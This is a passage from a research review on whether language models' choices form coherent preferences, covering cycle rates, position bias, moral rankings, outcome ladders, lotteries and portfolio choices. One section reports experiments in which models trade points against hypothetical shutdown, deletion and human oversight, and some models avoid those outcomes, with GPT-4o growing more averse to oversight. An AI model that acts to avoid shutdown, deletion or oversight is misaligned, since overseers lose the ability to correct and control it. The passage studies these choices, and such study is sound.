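The critic also noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked a smaller sum of money above a larger one, such as $600,000 above $800,000. The lead author attributed this to noise and said that asking about every pair often put the sums in the right order. These mistakes are not preference cycles, because fitted utilities are numbers and always form a ranking, so a cycle can occur only in the model's answers.

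### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

The most important objection to counting cycles is that the order of the options sometimes influences the answer more than their content does. Mazeika and colleagues found that when GPT-4o has no firm preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". They interpret this as a learned way to express indifference when the prompt does not allow a tie.

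The paper's main example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o takes the car over $1,000 and takes $10,000 over the car, whichever option is listed first. At $3,000, it answers "A" in both orders, so its choice depends on which option is listed first. The paper also shows that pooling the two orders makes the fitted utilities much more accurate for many models.

The same results would appear if position simply pushed every answer in one direction. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, describe choices with a Bradley-Terry model that includes such a push, α:

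P(i over j, with i listed first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j) + α)))

Suppose i scores 0.5 higher than j. Without any push, the model would choose i 62% of the time. With a push of 3 toward the first option, it chooses i 97% of the time when i comes first and 8% of the time when i comes second, or 52% after pooling. That is about 10.5 wins in 20 answers, which looks like a tie even though the model mildly prefers i. The car example cannot rule this out. It also cannot rule out a preferential gap, because a jump from $3,000 to $10,000 could settle a choice between options that the model cannot rank.

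Pooling keeps the right winner in this example, and would for any α, as long as both options gain equally from being listed first. If one option gains more, the pooled majority can go to the option with the lower score. The better fit after pooling is therefore good evidence that position distorts single answers, but weaker evidence that models use position to signal indifference.

### Making models do the task they choose

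Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten providers. Each model had to name its choice on the first line of its reply and then answer that question or begin that task. The researchers cut off the longer work tasks after 300 tokens, but the models had no information about this limit when they chose.

One set of options consisted of 200 questions in the style of the website Quora, with 20 in each of ten categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. The researchers constructed the questions in one category from what models write when free to write about anything. The other set consisted of 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of real work tasks, with 20 from each of nine industries. The researchers compared each item only with the same-numbered items in the other categories or industries, which gave 900 pairs and 2,400 triples of questions, and 720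 pairs and 1,680 triples of tasks.

Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to have lower cycle rates on the questions (the logarithm of the cycle rate correlated with the score at r = −0.67, p < 0.01). This extends the 2025 finding to newer models and to choices with at least one consequence, since the model has to do what it picked. The result does not show that the model has anything to gain or lose, and the researchers use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose.

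The order of the options can also affect the cycle rate in this design. The researchers randomized the order and counted cycles without pooling answers from both orders. A model that always named the first option would therefore produce cycles at the chance rate.

Several models came close to this. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. Models that reasoned before answering, either every time or selectively, had much smaller position effects. Their average effect on the work tasks was 101 Elo points, compared with 417 for models that answered without reasoning. A difference of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one.

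Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose position effect was 200 points or more. These models choose one position at least 76% of the time when the options are otherwise equal.

| Options | Models left | Correlation between capability and cycle rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Work tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

The trend on the questions remained after filtering, although a correlation based only on the models' ranks was weaker and no longer significant (−0.43, p = 0.13). The trend on the work tasks mostly disappeared. With only 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate trend, but the estimated work-task correlation was also small. Before filtering, the work-task correlation ranged from −0.41 to −0.63 across six other measures of capability, so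 models with strong position effects may have produced much of that trend.

The researchers consider the unfiltered results more representative because a cycle is incoherent whether position or an inconsistent ranking caused it. Mazeika and colleagues instead treat position-driven answers as ties. A model that always answers "A" would have a cycle rate near 25% by the first method and an even split on every pair by the second.

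The better method depends on the question. The unpooled rate describes the risk faced by someone who asks a model for a single judgement, because position affects that judgement too. Testing whether the model ranks the tasks themselves in a circle requires removing the effect of position first.

### Sixty sets of moral choices

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongs and asked which wrong in each pair was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats and a US ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans.

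The researchers took the scenarios from an existing collection that people had rated for severity, and sorted them into six blocks from most to least severe. The seven principles form 21 pairs in each block. The researchers counted the two orders of each pair separately, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model and 60 sets across the five models.

The researchers read the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token instead of sampling answers. Each query therefore gave an exact choice probability, so no violation could come from sampling noise. They had to switch reasoning off to do this, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

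Each set then went through three tests.

| Test | What a set must satisfy | Sets that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ranking | One ranking matches the model's choice in every pair at least half the time | 36 of 60 |
| Decisive ranking | One ranking matches the choice in every pair at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
| Mixture of rankings | Some combination of rankings, each used a fixed share of the time, gives all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

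The majority test checks for weak stochastic transitivity. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of 21 choices fit a ranking, so random choices would pass about once in 400 sets. A pass rate of 36 in 60 therefore shows a lot of order, although a set fails if even one of its 35 triples is cyclic.

A set can be decisive and still fail the mixture test. If a model picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, it could pick C over A at most 2% of the time under a mixture of rankings, so a rate of 10% fails the test. The low score on this test is therefore evidence against mixtures as an explanation of the choices within a set, but it does not mean that the choices contained many cycles.

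Swapping the order of the two situations changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of 30 blocks. In eight of the 30, it changed whether the set passed the majority test. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same result in both orders for one block, and the other three models had none.

Swapping the order of the options could change a ranking drastically. In the fourth block, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked the violation of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and the second least bad in the other. Its two rankings disagree on 18 of the 21 pairs, so in those pairs it favoured the same position both times. Both sets of choices still passed the majority test.

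The position of the options can produce rankings as well as cycles. If researchers always listed seven principles in the same order, a model that always named the first situation would rank the principles in that order. If the researchers then swapped every pair, the ranking would reverse, and both sets of answers would pass even the decisive test.

### How averaging creates a ranking

Researchers often average a model's answers across scenarios before analysing them. Here is a small example with three options and two sets of choices.

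| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Set 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Each set is a cycle, and neither fits a mixture of rankings. The two cycles run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel and leave the ranking A, B, C, which satisfies weak and strong stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition. The model never gave that ranking in either set, but anyone who saw only the last row would conclude that it ranks the options consistently, though not very firmly.

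Wasson and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they averaged each model's 12 sets.

| Model | Sets with a majority ranking | Sets fitting a mixture | Majority ranking after averaging? | Same ranking in any single set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes | Yes, in two |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | Yes | No |
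| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | No | Not applicable |

The paper's text lists GPT-5.2 among four models whose averaged ranking matches none of their sets, but the detailed results show GPT-5.2's averaged ranking in both orders of the fourth block. For the other three models, the averaged ranking appears in none of the 12 sets.

All four averaged rankings also fit a mixture of rankings, including Gemini's, although none of its individual sets did. Averaging makes this test easier to pass. If every set fits a mixture, their average must too, because one can average the shares of each ranking. The average can also fit a mixture when the individual sets do not.

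Majority rankings have no such protection. For example, no single set of Llama 4's choices had more than five cyclic triples, but its averaged choices had 11 out of 35, so averaging made the model look much less coherent than it was in any one set.

The averaged rankings of the other four models all put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. This agreement doesn't establish that the models share a human-like moral hierarchy. Human raters had judged the physical-care violation more severe than the loyalty violation in every block, so the models may be responding to how bad each act is rather than to the principle behind it.

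It is less clear how far this bears on the 2025 results. Mazeika and colleagues pool only repeated answers and the two orders of the same pair, whereas Wasson and colleagues also average across six blocks of different situations. A model might reasonably rank cruelty to cats above a disloyal joke, and some other act of disloyalty above a teacher's slap with a ruler. Averaging over such cases combines answers to different questions. The moral experiment therefore shows that pooling can create a ranking, but not how often pooling over order alone would do so. Researchers could find out by counting cycles separately in each order and comparing the result with the pooled rate.

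### How much order a low rate implies

A pooled cycle rate below 1% means that the model cannot be answering every question at random and that its pooled choices over those outcomes must come close to a ranking, though the ranking may be quite coarse.

Suppose a chooser sorts 500 outcomes into five tiers of 100, always prefers the higher tier, and tosses a coin between outcomes in the same tier. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if they are all in the same tier, because otherwise one of them beats both of the others or loses to both. About 3.9% of random triples come from a single tier, and a quarter of those form cycles. The cycle rate is therefore just under 1%, even though the chooser decides about one pair in five by coin toss.

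A list that ranges from an asteroid impact to a free kayak makes such tiers likely. Almost any chooser will rank the asteroid last, and then no triple that contains it can be a cycle. Cycle rates from different lists are therefore hard to compare, and a list of similar options is a tougher test than a list of very different ones. The largest models in the 2025 study may well have finer rankings than five tiers, but the cycle rate alone cannot establish this.

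For the moral choices, Wasson and colleagues list every triple that violated the majority test. There are 39 among the 2,100 triples in the 60 sets, a rate of 1.9% before any averaging. That rate is low, but 24 of the 60 sets contain at least one cycle, and most of the rankings change when the situations swap places. A cycle rate calculated within one presentation order cannot detect these changes, because a ranking and its reverse both have a rate of zero.

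The 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million triples, so even a 1% rate would mean about 207,000 cycles. Many of these could come from near-ties that a few more answers would resolve, but a money pump needs only one cycle in which the model strictly prefers each option to the next. To find such cycles, researchers would have to look for triples in which the model chooses firmly in every pair, whichever option is listed first. To test the near-even pairs, they would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then chooses it.

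## Testing choices as outcomes get better or worse

If a model would choose a kayak over $100, it should also choose a better kayak over $100. Its preferences are cyclic if it picks the kayak over $100, the better kayak over the original, and $100 over the better kayak. Researchers can look for such cycles by improving one option a little at a time and checking whether the model ever stops choosing it over the other. They also need to check that the model prefers each improved version to the one before, because otherwise its choices may fit a ranking they did not expect.

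### A hundred ladders

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applied this idea to outcomes from the 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues. The researchers turned each outcome into a ladder of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. In one ladder, shown in a presentation of the same title by their laboratory, MINT, the original outcome is a person being happy for ten minutes. In the worst version, the person feels only faint contentment, and in the best, they feel more intense happiness than ever before.

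The researchers left out outcomes with no obvious order from worse to better, such as jobs, and those that vary only in quantity, such as sums of money. Mazeika and colleagues had already varied quantities. They fitted the curve a·ln(N) + b to the utility of N units of a good and often found a very close fit, though they dropped goods that fitted badly. A smooth curve can hide a dip in utility between neighbouring quantities that a ladder is designed to find.

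Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the steps, human reviewers picked out 35 of the 146 ladders for revision, and GPT-5.5 then audited all 146. To keep a ladder, the researchers required GPT-5.5 to choose the better step in at least 95% of direct comparisons and to put all seven shuffled steps in the intended order. They also asked it whether each change from one step to the next affected only the intended property, and dropped a ladder if it clearly objected to at least four of the six changes. One hundred ladders met all three criteria. Only nine of the 146 received a clean verdict on all six changes, so at least 91 of the final 100 passed this lenient last check with at least one change that did not.

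The models then made two kinds of forced choice. In the first, they compared steps of the same ladder. In the second, they compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, such as "1 alligator is saved from death". The researchers asked about each of these pairs 20 times, ten in each order, and pooled the answers. Each pairing of a ladder with an outside statement gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, which makes 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next.

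The researchers tested ten models, six of them both with and without reasoning, for 16 configurations in total. On average, models chose the better step of a ladder 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of the curves passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. MINT gives an example from GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which has had further training. As happiness became more intense, its win rate against saving the alligator fell twice, once between mild and ordinary happiness and once between the two most intense kinds.

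Much of the drop from 97.3% to 59.5% comes from the scoring. The first figure is a share of single answers, while the second is a share of whole curves, and a curve fails if it dips even once. If dips occurred independently in about 8% of steps, roughly 60% of curves would pass. The result is similar if the direct comparisons are also scored all-or-nothing, since models got every answer right on 817 of 1,500 ladders (54.5%). The base model did not take the direct-comparison test, and without it the average pass rate for curves is 62.8%.

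### Reasoning, size and subject

Turning on reasoning raised the pass rate at all three sizes of GPT-5.4. The table also shows the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend by the Jonckheere-Terpstra test, which checks whether the model chooses the ladder statement more often as the steps improve.

| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a rising trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
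|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning improved the main score for five of the six models but reduced the share of rising curves for all six, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves. Reasoning could also have made the models less sensitive to the order of the options, as Wang and colleagues found for other choices. The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which told the model to take its time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning setting.

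Pass rates did not steadily rise or fall with model size. The middle model, GPT-5.4 Mini, had the highest pass rate of the three sizes both with and without reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make preferences more coherent. Three sizes from one family are little evidence against the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found across 23 models.

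Pass rates also varied by subject. Without reasoning, models averaged 38% on personal freedom, 40% on religion and 68% on life and species. With reasoning, the average rose to 89% on life and species, but only to 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. The researchers suggest that people disagree more about freedom and religion, so the training data contain conflicting judgements that the models reproduce. They also argue that noise alone would have affected all subjects equally.

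These differences are based on very few ladders: three for personal freedom, four for life and species, and one for religion. When GPT-5.4 reasoned, it improved from 7% to 10% on religion, or from two passing curves to three. Noise would also affect some subjects more than others, because it matters most when the ladder statement and the outside statement are close in value, and hardly at all when one of them wins every time.

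### Why flat curves pass

A flat curve never falls, so it passes. A model that ignored the differences between the steps could get a perfect score. So could a model that always answered "A", because pooling the two orders would put its win rate at 50% at every step.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the two flattest sets of average curves and the highest and third-highest pass rates. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% of its curves passed without such a trend. For most other configurations, the same calculation does not show that any curve passed this way.

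A flat curve can still reflect a sensible preference. Someone might always save the alligator, however intense the ten minutes of happiness would be, or always choose even slight happiness over some trivial event. Opus 4.6 chose the better step in more than 98% of direct comparisons, so it could tell the steps apart. It may have had firm priorities between the ladders and the outside statements. But flat curves are weak evidence about whether its preferences are coherent as outcomes improve, because no step on the ladder changed its choice.

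A preferential gap can also produce a flat curve. If a model cannot rank happiness against the alligator, several small improvements might leave its choices evenly split. The pass rate does not distinguish such a gap from a firm priority, although the two have different implications for money pumps.

### How noise can make a curve fail

A curve fails this score if the win rate dips at any step, however slightly. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90%. If these were a model's true choice probabilities and its 20 answers at each step were independent, the observed win rates would rise without a dip only about 40% of the time. The model would therefore fail on about 60% of such curves, even though its preferences always moved in the right direction.

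Less decisive choices are even more likely to fail because of sampling noise. If the true probability is 50% at every step and the answers are independent, the curve passes about 0.2% of the time. The model that always answers "A" has the same pooled probability but passes every time. A curve that jumps from 0% to 100% at one step cannot fail, because it has no sampling noise.

The real trials had less noise than these examples because they ran at temperature 0, where a model normally gives its most probable answer every time. If all ten answers in each order agreed, the pooled win rate could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and any dip would be a repeatable change of answer in at least one order. But repeated trials at temperature 0 don't measure how close the choice was. If a slight change in wording lowered the probability of choosing the ladder statement from 51% to 49%, all ten answers would switch.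 The repeats also aren't independent, so the trend test may produce more significant results than it should.

The researchers describe a way to estimate how often sampling noise would produce the observed dips, by repeatedly simulating each curve from its win rates, but they report no results for it. They also acknowledge that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring steps, in which case a dip would come from the ladder's wording.

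The lowest score, 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, is the hardest to interpret because the researchers calculated it from the model's exact probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so even a tiny reversal can make a curve fail. Probabilities of 99.1, 99.3 and 99.2% at three steps would fail, while a model that gave the same answer every time would pass with three scores of 100%. The base model's score is therefore not comparable with the 79.5% for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning. MINT nevertheless says that the GLM-4.5 result strongly supports the view that a base model is a mixture of many personas, from which later training selects.

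Ajayi and colleagues anticipated the objection that their main score is too strict and added three checks.

| Check | What it measures | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting curve | How much of the variation in win rates a steadily rising or steadily falling curve explains | 93.2% |
| Trend test | The share of curves with a significant upward trend | 77.2% |
| Prediction test | The share of ladders on which knowing the step improves predictions of unseen choices | 95.1% |

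For the prediction test, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 80% of the pairs on each ladder, using the step and the identity of the outside statement to predict choices. They then measured how well it separated wins from losses in the remaining pairs, on a scale where chance scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The average was 0.918, compared with 0.664 after they shuffled the step labels. The shuffled score is above 0.5 because some outside statements are easier to beat than others.

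The checks show that the models respond to the ladders, mostly in the right direction. For example, the base model passed the prediction test on 99% of ladders and had a significant upward trend on 87.4% of its curves, despite its pass rate of 10.1%. The researchers conclude that models are sensitive to improvements without having fully ordered preferences. This describes the answers fairly, but small random errors around a rising curve would produce the same combination of results.

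### Points against shutdown, deletion and oversight

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) varied the severity of a penalty while keeping the other options the same. In their game, a model is told to maximise its points, and it chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many. In five versions, choosing 3 also brings a penalty: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 brings free time as a reward. The researchers set each penalty or reward, none of which was real, at 11 levels of intensity, from 0 to 10, and collected 50 answers at each level.

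Testing eight models gave 48 combinations of model and consequence. In 23 of them, a logistic regression found a statistically significant relation between the intensity of the consequence and how often the model took the three points. Some models changed their choices abruptly. Claude Opus 4.1 took the points when there was no chance of deletion and stopped as soon as there was any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the chance of deletion reached 50%.

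The researchers then sorted the combinations by statistical significance, the shape of the response and effect size. They measured effect size with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between low and high intensities by the spread within each group.

| Category | Requirements | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Significant, d above 0.8, smooth change in one direction | 1 |
| Threshold-based | Significant, d above 0.5, smooth change or a sudden switch, in one direction | 4 |
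| Weak | Significant, d above 0.2, any shape | 17 |
| No trade-off | Everything else | 26 |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the first two groups, five of the 48 combinations, as showing meaningful preference coherence. They conclude that current models lack unified preference structures, but their categories do not measure whether choices fit a ranking. In 14 of the 26 combinations with no trade-off, the model's choices were equally distributed at every intensity. A model that always takes the points, whatever the threat, is consistent and may just be following the stated goal. Its flat response fails this test, although it would have passed on the ladder score.

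The "weak" label is also misleading. All 17 combinations in this group had a significant effect and a d above 0.5, and they missed the group above only because their responses had an irregular shape. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions ranged from one extreme to the other, with a d of 3.56. As with the ladders, a single reversal disqualifies a response. If the true share taking the points fell from 60% to 55% between two levels, samples of 50 would show a rise by chance about 27% of the time.

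The only adaptive result came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, again when the consequence was capability restrictions. The published prompt for this consequence uses a scale from no shutdown time to the longest shutdown imaginable, apparently by mistake, so the model may have been weighing shutdown time instead of capability restrictions.

A model might also avoid shutdown only because it would lose the chance to earn points later. To test this, the researchers told the models that it was the final round and collected ten answers at each level. Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses hardly changed, which counts against that explanation. GPT-4o became less averse to losing computing power, as the explanation predicts, but more averse to oversight, which the explanation does not predict.

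In the final round, the slope of GPT-5's response to capability restrictions shrank only from −0.20 to −0.16. The response was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers took as support for the explanation. But that round had a fifth as many answers, and with so few, even the original slope would have been only borderline significant, with a p-value of about 0.06.

### How this fits with few cycles

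Distinguishing dips from cycles removes most of the apparent conflict with the 2025 study, which found cycle rates below 1%. Wasson and colleagues point out that variable answers are not in themselves irrational, and that we can attribute a preference only if we have a standard for what share of the answers must favour one option. The usual standard is a majority. In the table, a model chooses step 5 of a ladder over step 4 in 97% of direct comparisons, and B is a statement from outside the ladder.

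| Step 4 over B | Step 5 over B | Ladder score | Cycle in majority choices? | Strong stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | fails | No | fails |
| 60% | 40% | fails | Yes | fails |
| 50% | 50% | passes | No | fails |
| 100% | 100% | passes | No | passes |

In the first row, the model prefers both steps to B, so its majority choices fit the ranking step 5, step 4, B. The dip violates the strong and moderate forms of stochastic transitivity but not the weak form. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of the strong form in every model and dataset they tested, and showed that no single ranking with the same noise on every option could explain them. Ajayi and colleagues define a count of curves on which the model significantly changes its preferred option more than once, which would help to separate dips from cycles, but they do not report the results.

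Even if every failing curve contained a true cycle, the cycle rate could be low. Suppose a model always prefers a higher step to a lower one, and prefers steps 4, 6 and 7 to B but B to steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. Combining B with any two of the seven steps gives 21 possible triples, and only the one with steps 4 and 5 is a cycle. If 40.5% of curves looked like this and the rest had no cycles, the pass rate would be 59.5% and the cycle rate across these triples would be about 1.9%.

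The two studies also use different kinds of triples. Few of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled contain two nearly identical options, whereas every ladder consists of closely related options, and a small change in how the model reads one of them can reverse a choice. A model can therefore rank asteroid impacts, kayaks and pet parrots consistently and still be unreliable about whether a slightly happier person is worth more than an alligator. The low cycle rate among very different outcomes is little evidence that the model's judgement between two similar cases is reliable.

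## Choices over lotteries and money

Most of the tests so far asked models to choose between sure outcomes. Such choices cannot test independence and continuity, two of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, or show whether anyone could profit from a model's inconsistencies. To study these questions, researchers have asked models to choose between gambles, pick investments, and name prices and probabilities.

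### Expected utility and its axioms

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' choices fit expected utility. They included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices. They compared this fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The average gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU.

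The gap also shrank for implicit lotteries, where the model has to work out the probabilities itself. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election is a lottery over the candidates who might win it, so its utility should be the average of theirs, weighted by their chances. The correlation between MMLU score and the gap was −0.68 for these lotteries.

A model can satisfy the axioms and still show a large gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the expected utility of its outcomes. This is because the distance between two utilities in the Thurstone model depends on how reliably the model prefers one option to the other, while in the theorem it depends on choices between lotteries. Suppose a model chooses B over A 98% of the time and C over B 70% of the time, and splits evenly between B and a 50–50 lottery over A and C. These preferences can satisfy all four axioms,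 with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C. But if every option is equally noisy, the fitted utilities are about 0, 2.05 and 2.58. The lottery gets 2.05, the same as B, although the average for A and C is 1.29. The gap may also shrink with model size partly because larger models answer more consistently, which makes their utilities easier to estimate.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote separate questions for each axiom. The model could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

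| Axiom | Example of the choice | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | The answer depends on the order, or the model calls the options incomparable |
| Transitivity | Each pair from a lie that saves a life, a truth that leads to a death and a silence that leads to a death | The three answers form a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for sure, or a p% chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with p rising from 0 to 100 in steps of 5 | The model switches between the two more than once |
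| Independence | A 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise | The preference differs from the one without the shared chance of $10 |

Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied more with basic requirements of rationality than models that answered without reasoning. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even these basic requirements, and they estimated utilities only for reasoning models.

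A model can pass some of these tests without satisfying the axioms behind them. In the transitivity example, a model that judges the lie better than either death cannot produce a cycle, whatever it answers about truth and silence. The continuity test detects erratic switching but can miss violations of the axiom itself. Someone who refuses any risk of getting only $10 violates continuity but still passes, because they switch only once, when the chance of $30 reaches 100%, and take the sure $20 until then.

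The continuity and independence questions also include an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model can pass both by calculating expected values, so reasoning models may do better partly because they are better at arithmetic. Even without this instruction, reasoning models tended to maximise expected money. When Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble with an expected value 5 to 15% higher or lower, its choices switched sharply near the point where the two were equal.

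This model's choices were much less orderly when it wasn't told the odds. It strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. Elga and Gustafsson designed their money pump for agents with this kind of preference, but Tak and colleagues did not try to exploit the model's preference.

### Portfolios with two numbers

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose an investment portfolio for the year. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk, and ended with "I choose Option". The model had to answer with a single token, so it could not reason first. Buchanan and Foster combined returns of 2 to 18% with standard deviations of 10 to 55% to make 170 portfolios, and scored each model on six conditions.

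| Condition | What the model must do | Range of scores (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer with one of the listed letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for every model |
| Continuity | Change its choice at some point as one portfolio gradually improves past another | 1.000 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857–1.000 |
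| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios after the researchers add one that is worse than both | 0.122–0.920 |

Several of these names mean something different in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. A model can have preferential gaps even if it always answers "A" or "B". The continuity test varies returns and risks instead of mixing lotteries, and a model that jumps from one portfolio to the other also passes it. The last condition is about adding a third option to the menu, whereas the independence axiom is about mixing a third lottery into both options.

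Models did worst on the last two conditions. When the two portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning that on average they gave one letter more than 95% of the probability. Favoring one letter does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can decide the choice when they are nearly equal.

Buchanan and Foster asked each question in both orders and averaged the log-odds, which kept the order of the options from distorting the transitivity, monotonicity and continuity scores. This works better than pooling the answers, which turned a 62% preference for option i into 52% in the earlier Bradley-Terry example. In that example, the log-odds of choosing i are 3.5 in one order and −2.5 in the other, so their average is 0.5, which gives the correct 62%.

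Adding an inferior portfolio often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15. Such a change could turn an even split into 94% to 6%, but would not reverse odds of 1,000 to 1. Buchanan and Foster therefore conclude that the ranking stays fairly stable but the strength of preference does not, and that this instability is visible only when a model is nearly indifferent.

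These scores don't reliably show which models the extra portfolio affects most, because some models are far more decisive than others. Buchanan and Foster estimate that an extra percentage point of return raises a portfolio's log-odds of being chosen by about 1.48 for Gemma 4 31B but only 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had the best score, 0.920, but converting both models' scores into returns suggests that the extra portfolio shifted Llama's valuations by roughly 4.1 percentage points and Gemma's by roughly 1.8.

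### Cycles among numbers and among values

Buchanan and Foster's transitivity scores averaged 0.977, and four models scored 1.000. Their text gives the lowest score as 0.957, but their detailed results show 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They scored only triples in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Random choices would therefore score 0.5 on average, rather than the 0.75 expected if all triples were scored.

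On average, 2.3% of the scored triples were cycles. Wasson and colleagues found cycles in 1.9% of triples of moral wrongs, but that is a share of all triples, not just those that form a chain. If a chooser has a ranking and the labels A, B and C are random, only a third of triples form a chain. Counting the moral choices in the same way as the portfolio choices would give a cycle rate of about 5.5%, more than twice the rate for portfolios. The comparison is rough because the models differ and only Buchanan and Foster corrected for position.

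Portfolios are easy to rank because a model can score each one separately. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. The formula explained 89 to 98% of the variation in log-odds. A chooser who applies such a formula cannot produce a cycle.

Having only two attributes also makes cycles less likely. In about half of random draws of three portfolios, one portfolio is better than both others in return and risk, or worse than both in return and risk. Those three portfolios cannot form a cycle if the model always prefers a portfolio that is better on both attributes, as all twelve models did in the monotonicity test.

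Choices between options described with numbers can still form a cycle, however, as when the person with the three lottery tickets ignored small differences in chance. Tversky's gambles were designed to elicit this kind of cycle from people. Song and colleagues found few violations of transitivity with these gambles, so the models they tested probably did not rely much on ignoring small differences.

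Moral wrongs have no shared unit of measurement, and a model can compare each pair on a different value. It might judge A worse than B because A causes more pain, B worse than C because B is less fair, and C worse than A because C betrays a friend. Each judgement has a reason, but together they form a cycle, so they don't rank the three wrongs.

Near-ties offer another explanation. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* that older research on people found cycles mostly among options of nearly equal value. Wasson and colleagues grouped the wrongs in their study by severity, which made near-ties more likely. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the same models sets of portfolios that are as close to each other in value as the wrongs are in severity.

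### Prices that do not add up

Some systems use a language model to estimate how much a person would pay for something, which requires more than ranking the options. Ford and colleagues tested whether such estimates agree with one another. They gave six models short descriptions of a customer, such as a traveller whose main priority is a low fare, and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the customer would pay for an item, without showing its price. In the second, they showed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

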